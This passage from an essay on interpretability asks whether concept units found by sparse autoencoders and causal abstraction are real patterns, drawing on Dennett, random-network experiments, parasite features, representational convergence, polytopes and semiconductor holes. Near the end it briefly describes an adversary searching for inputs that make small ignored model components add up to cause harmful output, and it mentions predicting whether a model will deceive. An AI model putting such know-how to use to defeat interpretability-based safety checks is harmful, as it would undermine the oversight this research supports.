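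Instrumentalists think that units are useful summaries. An average household size of 2.4 people can help in planning a water supply, even though no household has 2.4 people. This view easily explains why the best size for an SAE depends on the task, since one summary needn't suit every purpose. It less easily explains why some summaries let researchers control a model and others don't.

Daniel Dennett proposed a position between these in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He held that a pattern in some data is real if a description that uses it is shorter than a list of the data bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, an image of 900 black and white dots might show stripes, but with some randomly chosen dots in the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes takes only a few bits, and listing the exceptions takes about 73 more if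 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 if 10 per cent are and 730 if 25 per cent are. At 50 per cent, listing the exceptions takes all 900 bits, so describing the stripes saves nothing and they are not a real pattern by Dennett's criterion.

Real patterns also support prediction. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. The rule covers only individual cells, but some five-cell patterns, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. Someone who tracks the gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell.

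Dennett accepted that two people can find different real patterns in the same data, for instance if one prefers a simpler rule with more exceptions. His criterion can still favour one list of units over another. In the example of three colours and three shapes, specifying which atoms are active takes 3.17 bits with either six atoms (log₂ 3 + log₂ 3) or nine (log₂ 9). But a full description must also include the atoms themselves, and six directions take less space than nine. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the two lists would contain 200 and 10,000 directions. The shorter list also predicts the activation vector for a combination that has never occurred. However, if the only pictures were blue squares and red circles, two atoms, one for each combination, would give a shorter description.

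Machine learning papers seldom state which view they take. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to infer it using four positions from structuralism, a family of views in the philosophy of science. Structural realists hold that structures exist in nature and that science discovers them, while structural idealists hold that people impose them on experience to organise it and make predictions. Eliminative structuralists believe that only structures exist, so a neuron would be only a node in a network of relations. Non-eliminative structuralists accept that individual things exist too, but define them by their positions in an abstract structure.

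Culcu classified three of five papers as idealist, one as eliminative, one as non-eliminative and none as realist. This is too little evidence for a conclusion about the field. One person did all the coding and chose the papers partly because they were easy to follow, and all five date from 2020 or earlier, before the recent work on SAEs. One paper counted as idealist partly because of a passage about why people want interpretable models, which doesn't settle whether anyone imposes structure on a network's representations. The classification also groups together structure that comes from training and structure that comes from human purposes, although only the second casts doubt on whether the units are independent of the method.

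### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If SAEs impose their units, they should find them even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on several random versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. A third was the model before any training.

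They also ran a control in which there was nothing to find, replacing the trained model's embeddings with random noise. The noise was drawn afresh for every token occurrence, so "dog" had a different vector each time.

A language model wrote a label for each of 100 atoms per SAE, then used the label to judge whether the marked tokens in a set of passages activated the atom. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

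The control shows that the SAE and the labelling method don't find convincing units in just anything. A random network still contains some structure, because every "dog" starts from the same vector. Suppose the embeddings are x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active as before, but along new directions. An atom for the word "dog" in a random network can therefore be a real pattern in Dennett's sense, though it comes from the text and not from training.

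Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the atoms of trained and random models. They used entropy to measure how widely an atom's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if the atom responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the atoms there stood for more abstract properties. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise.

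If a method found equally convincing units in random and trained networks, that would be evidence that the units depend on the method. The random network's units were as convincing as the trained network's by their label scores, but not by their entropy. The experiment therefore discredits the scores as evidence of learned concepts, without showing that trained networks have none. Heap and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

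A more worrying result comes from randomizing part of the SAE rather than the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this in three ways, mainly with Gemma 2 2B. The first kind of SAE had fixed random directions for its atoms and learned only when to use them. The second had fixed random encoder weights and learned only the thresholds and the directions. In the third, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

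| Test | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of atoms | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few atoms | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output through atoms | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE can evidently do well on all four tests without having found the network's own directions. But the third kind of SAE is less random than it sounds. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training can point this component anywhere. The atom could thus have a similarity of 0.6 to one of the network's own directions, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of only 0.02. So success with such atoms is compatible with the network having its own units, which the SAE has found only roughly.

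### Reading any algorithm into a network

Researchers who want stronger evidence often turn to causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Take sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". An algorithm for this could use one variable to record whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and choose the answer accordingly. The test has five steps:

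1. Run the network on two sentences and record an activation vector from each.
2. Apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites each vector as a new list of numbers, a few of which are supposed to hold the variable.
3. Copy those few numbers from the second list into the first.
4. Undo the map and let the network finish the first sentence.
5. Check whether its answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same change to its variable.

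Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct answers. Researchers train the map to maximize this accuracy, and usually restrict it to rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without that restriction, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some map gives a perfect score. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs have different activation vectors in every layer, that every answer can be reached from some activation vector in every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

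Since every input has its own vector, such a map can identify the input, look up the value of the algorithm's variable as if in a codebook, and write it in the required place. After the copying step, it can turn the altered list into an activation vector that makes the network give the required answer. The map would then be performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

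The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent on this task using a small network with random weights. On the task with names, they scored 100 per cent using Pythia models with random weights.

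When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Another algorithm, which began by copying the first of the four items, scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of map. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that the map will work on new inputs.

### Who sets the limits

One way to make the test informative again is to allow only linear maps. On the task with names, linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the Pythia model was fully trained, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. The restriction also makes sense because a layer starts by calculating weighted sums, so a linear map extracts only what the next layer could easily extract.

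A researcher who allows only linear maps has already assumed that the network represents its variables linearly, so the result can't be evidence for that assumption. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and they recommend that researchers set the limit case by case.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same problem for physical objects decades ago. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the two debates in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that a network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, but deny that all of them explain what it does. In their view, a good explanation should be compact and predict what the network will do in new situations.

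Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child is comparing the two relations, she should also succeed with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A codebook of shapes and faces gives no basis for predicting how she will do with arrows. Similarly, a map that fails on new names has not captured a general variable for the order of names. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict whether a language model will succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, the task may be to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the new version may use a different currency.

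Testing predictions on new inputs is a better answer than fixing the form of the map in advance. Researchers' purposes influence which inputs they choose, but researchers don't control whether the predictions come true. This standard is close to Dennett's, and it would allow curved representations if they improved the predictions enough to justify the extra complexity.

Testing on new inputs matters even when the map is linear, because a linear map can join two unrelated directions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a language model with one extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. No later part of the model uses this neuron. Suppose its value is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Suppose also that a second number is −0.5 for singular nouns and 0.5 for plural ones, and that a positive value causes the model to write "are". Then "the man next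 to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), and the model correctly continues both with "is".

Suppose we now copy the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from the woman's vector to the man's. The two vectors differ by 1.41 along this direction, so the copy adds (1, 1) to the man's vector, which becomes (0, 0.5). The model then writes "are", which makes it look as if the model has a rule that women take plural verbs, although it never uses gender to choose a verb.

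Swapping two sentences about women would expose this simple version, because the model would still write "is" where the supposed rule requires "are". But the researchers also found parasite features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be genuine.

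### Agreement between networks

If networks that differ in design and training arrive at similar representations, a realist can argue that the best explanation is that the world has divisions any good learner will find. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT called a version of this idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that a single reality lies behind its many appearances.

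One study compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures. For each item, it measured what share of the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model were also the picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If there were 1,000 items and ten neighbours for each, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement was well above chance but far from complete.

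Later tests have given mixed support. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell learned to translate one text model's vectors into another's without matched examples, which would be difficult unless the two spaces had a similar shape. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that some similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks are otherwise unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in overall geometry between vision and language models disappeared, although the models still tended to place the same items near each other.

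The main objection is that the networks share training data produced by people. Text models learn from many of the same web pages, and vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take and captions that people wrote. Agreement between the networks may therefore reflect how people divide up the world. This is almost certainly true of the days of the week, because a seven-day week is a human convention. But a realist can reply that people have separate words for dogs and cats because the animals really are different. A better test would use networks trained on data that people neither selected nor described, such as recordings from a camera carried by an animal.

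Even if two networks had identical distances between their activation vectors, this would not settle which units either network has. Rotating all of a layer's activation vectors changes their directions but preserves the distances between them, so two networks can represent the same things as similar without sharing a list of directions. Networks can converge on the same distances while SAEs trained on a single network with different seeds learn different features.

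### Polytopes

Some of a network's structure doesn't depend on the method used to study it. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on or off, and as long as no neuron switches, the network is a single linear function plus a constant. Each pattern of on and off neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region of the input space, called a polytope. In 2022, Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed using these regions, or groups of similar ones, instead of directions as the units of interpretation.

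A network can solve the earlier joke example, in which a text is a joke if exactly one of two neurons is on, by calculating

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. It computes x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and x₂ − x₁ when x₂ is larger. The formulas for these two regions describe the network exactly, but no single direction in the input space separates jokes from other texts.

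Polytopes satisfy independence of method better than SAE atoms do, because the weights alone determine their boundaries. But there are very many of them. Ten ReLU neurons with two inputs can create up to 56 regions, and the number grows very quickly with more inputs and layers. A complete list of regions would usually be far longer than a list of the weights, so it would fail Dennett's test of compression. Researchers could shorten the list by grouping similar regions, but the limits of each group would then depend on what they chose to count as similar. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their regions have no exact boundaries.

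### Holes in a semiconductor

Some things in physics are neither basic nor invented. In a silicon crystal, electrons fill nearly all the places in the bonds between atoms. If an electron is missing, a neighbouring one can move into the gap, leaving another gap where it was. The gap, called a hole, moves through the crystal as if it were a particle with a positive charge. A hole is a quasiparticle, a pattern in the collective behaviour of many particles that acts like a single particle.

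Physicists can count the holes in a semiconductor, and by Dennett's standard holes are real patterns, even though they can't exist outside a material and their effective mass depends on which material they are in. A cubic centimetre of silicon has about 2 × 10²³ electrons in its bonds, and adding a little boron might create 10¹⁶ holes, so describing the current in terms of holes means tracking 20 million times fewer things. A hole's charge and effective mass together predict how it responds to electric and magnetic fields.

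If concept units are like holes, they needn't be basic parts of the network, but they would have to exist at some scale in it. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, approach the question of scale through renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to replace a detailed description with a coarser one and track which details still matter.

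Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cutoff. An implicit cutoff is the finest level of detail that a network has learned to represent, given its size, data and training. An explicit cutoff comes from the researcher's tool, for example from the number of atoms in an SAE. They compare the splitting of atoms in larger SAEs to looking at a material at a finer resolution. They think a good tool may give a coarser description than the network does, but should not divide things more finely.

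The comparison with holes sets several requirements.

| What is true of holes | What it would require of concept units | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The material determines the scale at which they exist | The network, not the size of the SAE, determines how finely its concepts divide | SAE atoms keep splitting, and nobody has identified the network's own cutoff |
| Different measurements of their number agree | Different tools and training runs find the same units | Many SAE atoms don't recur with a different seed |
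| A few properties predict their behaviour in new conditions | A unit's effects in some contexts predict its effects in others | Partial, such as swapping "France" for "China" in several kinds of question |
| Physicists can estimate the error from ignoring individual electrons | Researchers can limit how much the ignored details could change the output | Untested in large language models |

Block-sparse featurizers might make the second requirement easier to meet if much of the disagreement between SAEs comes from dividing up curves. However, the researcher still has to choose a block size.

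Greenspan and colleagues call the last requirement separation of scales, and it is the most important one for safety. Suppose a description of a model leaves out 1,000 small components, each of which can change the log-odds of a harmful answer by at most 0.001. If their effects are independent and random in sign, the total is typically no more than about √1000 × 0.001, or 0.03, which hardly matters. If they all push the same way, the total can reach 1, enough to raise a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent. Holes are reliable partly because nothing arranges the electrons in a crystal so that their small effects add up. But someone trying to make a model misbehave could search for inputs that make the effects of these components add up.

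Greenspan and colleagues expect to establish separation of scales first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They conjecture that networks have a natural scale, and suspect that any such scale would combine several quantities that researchers now measure separately. Which details matter would also depend on the behaviour being predicted, so a unit could be essential for predicting a model's grammar but irrelevant to predicting whether it will deceive someone.
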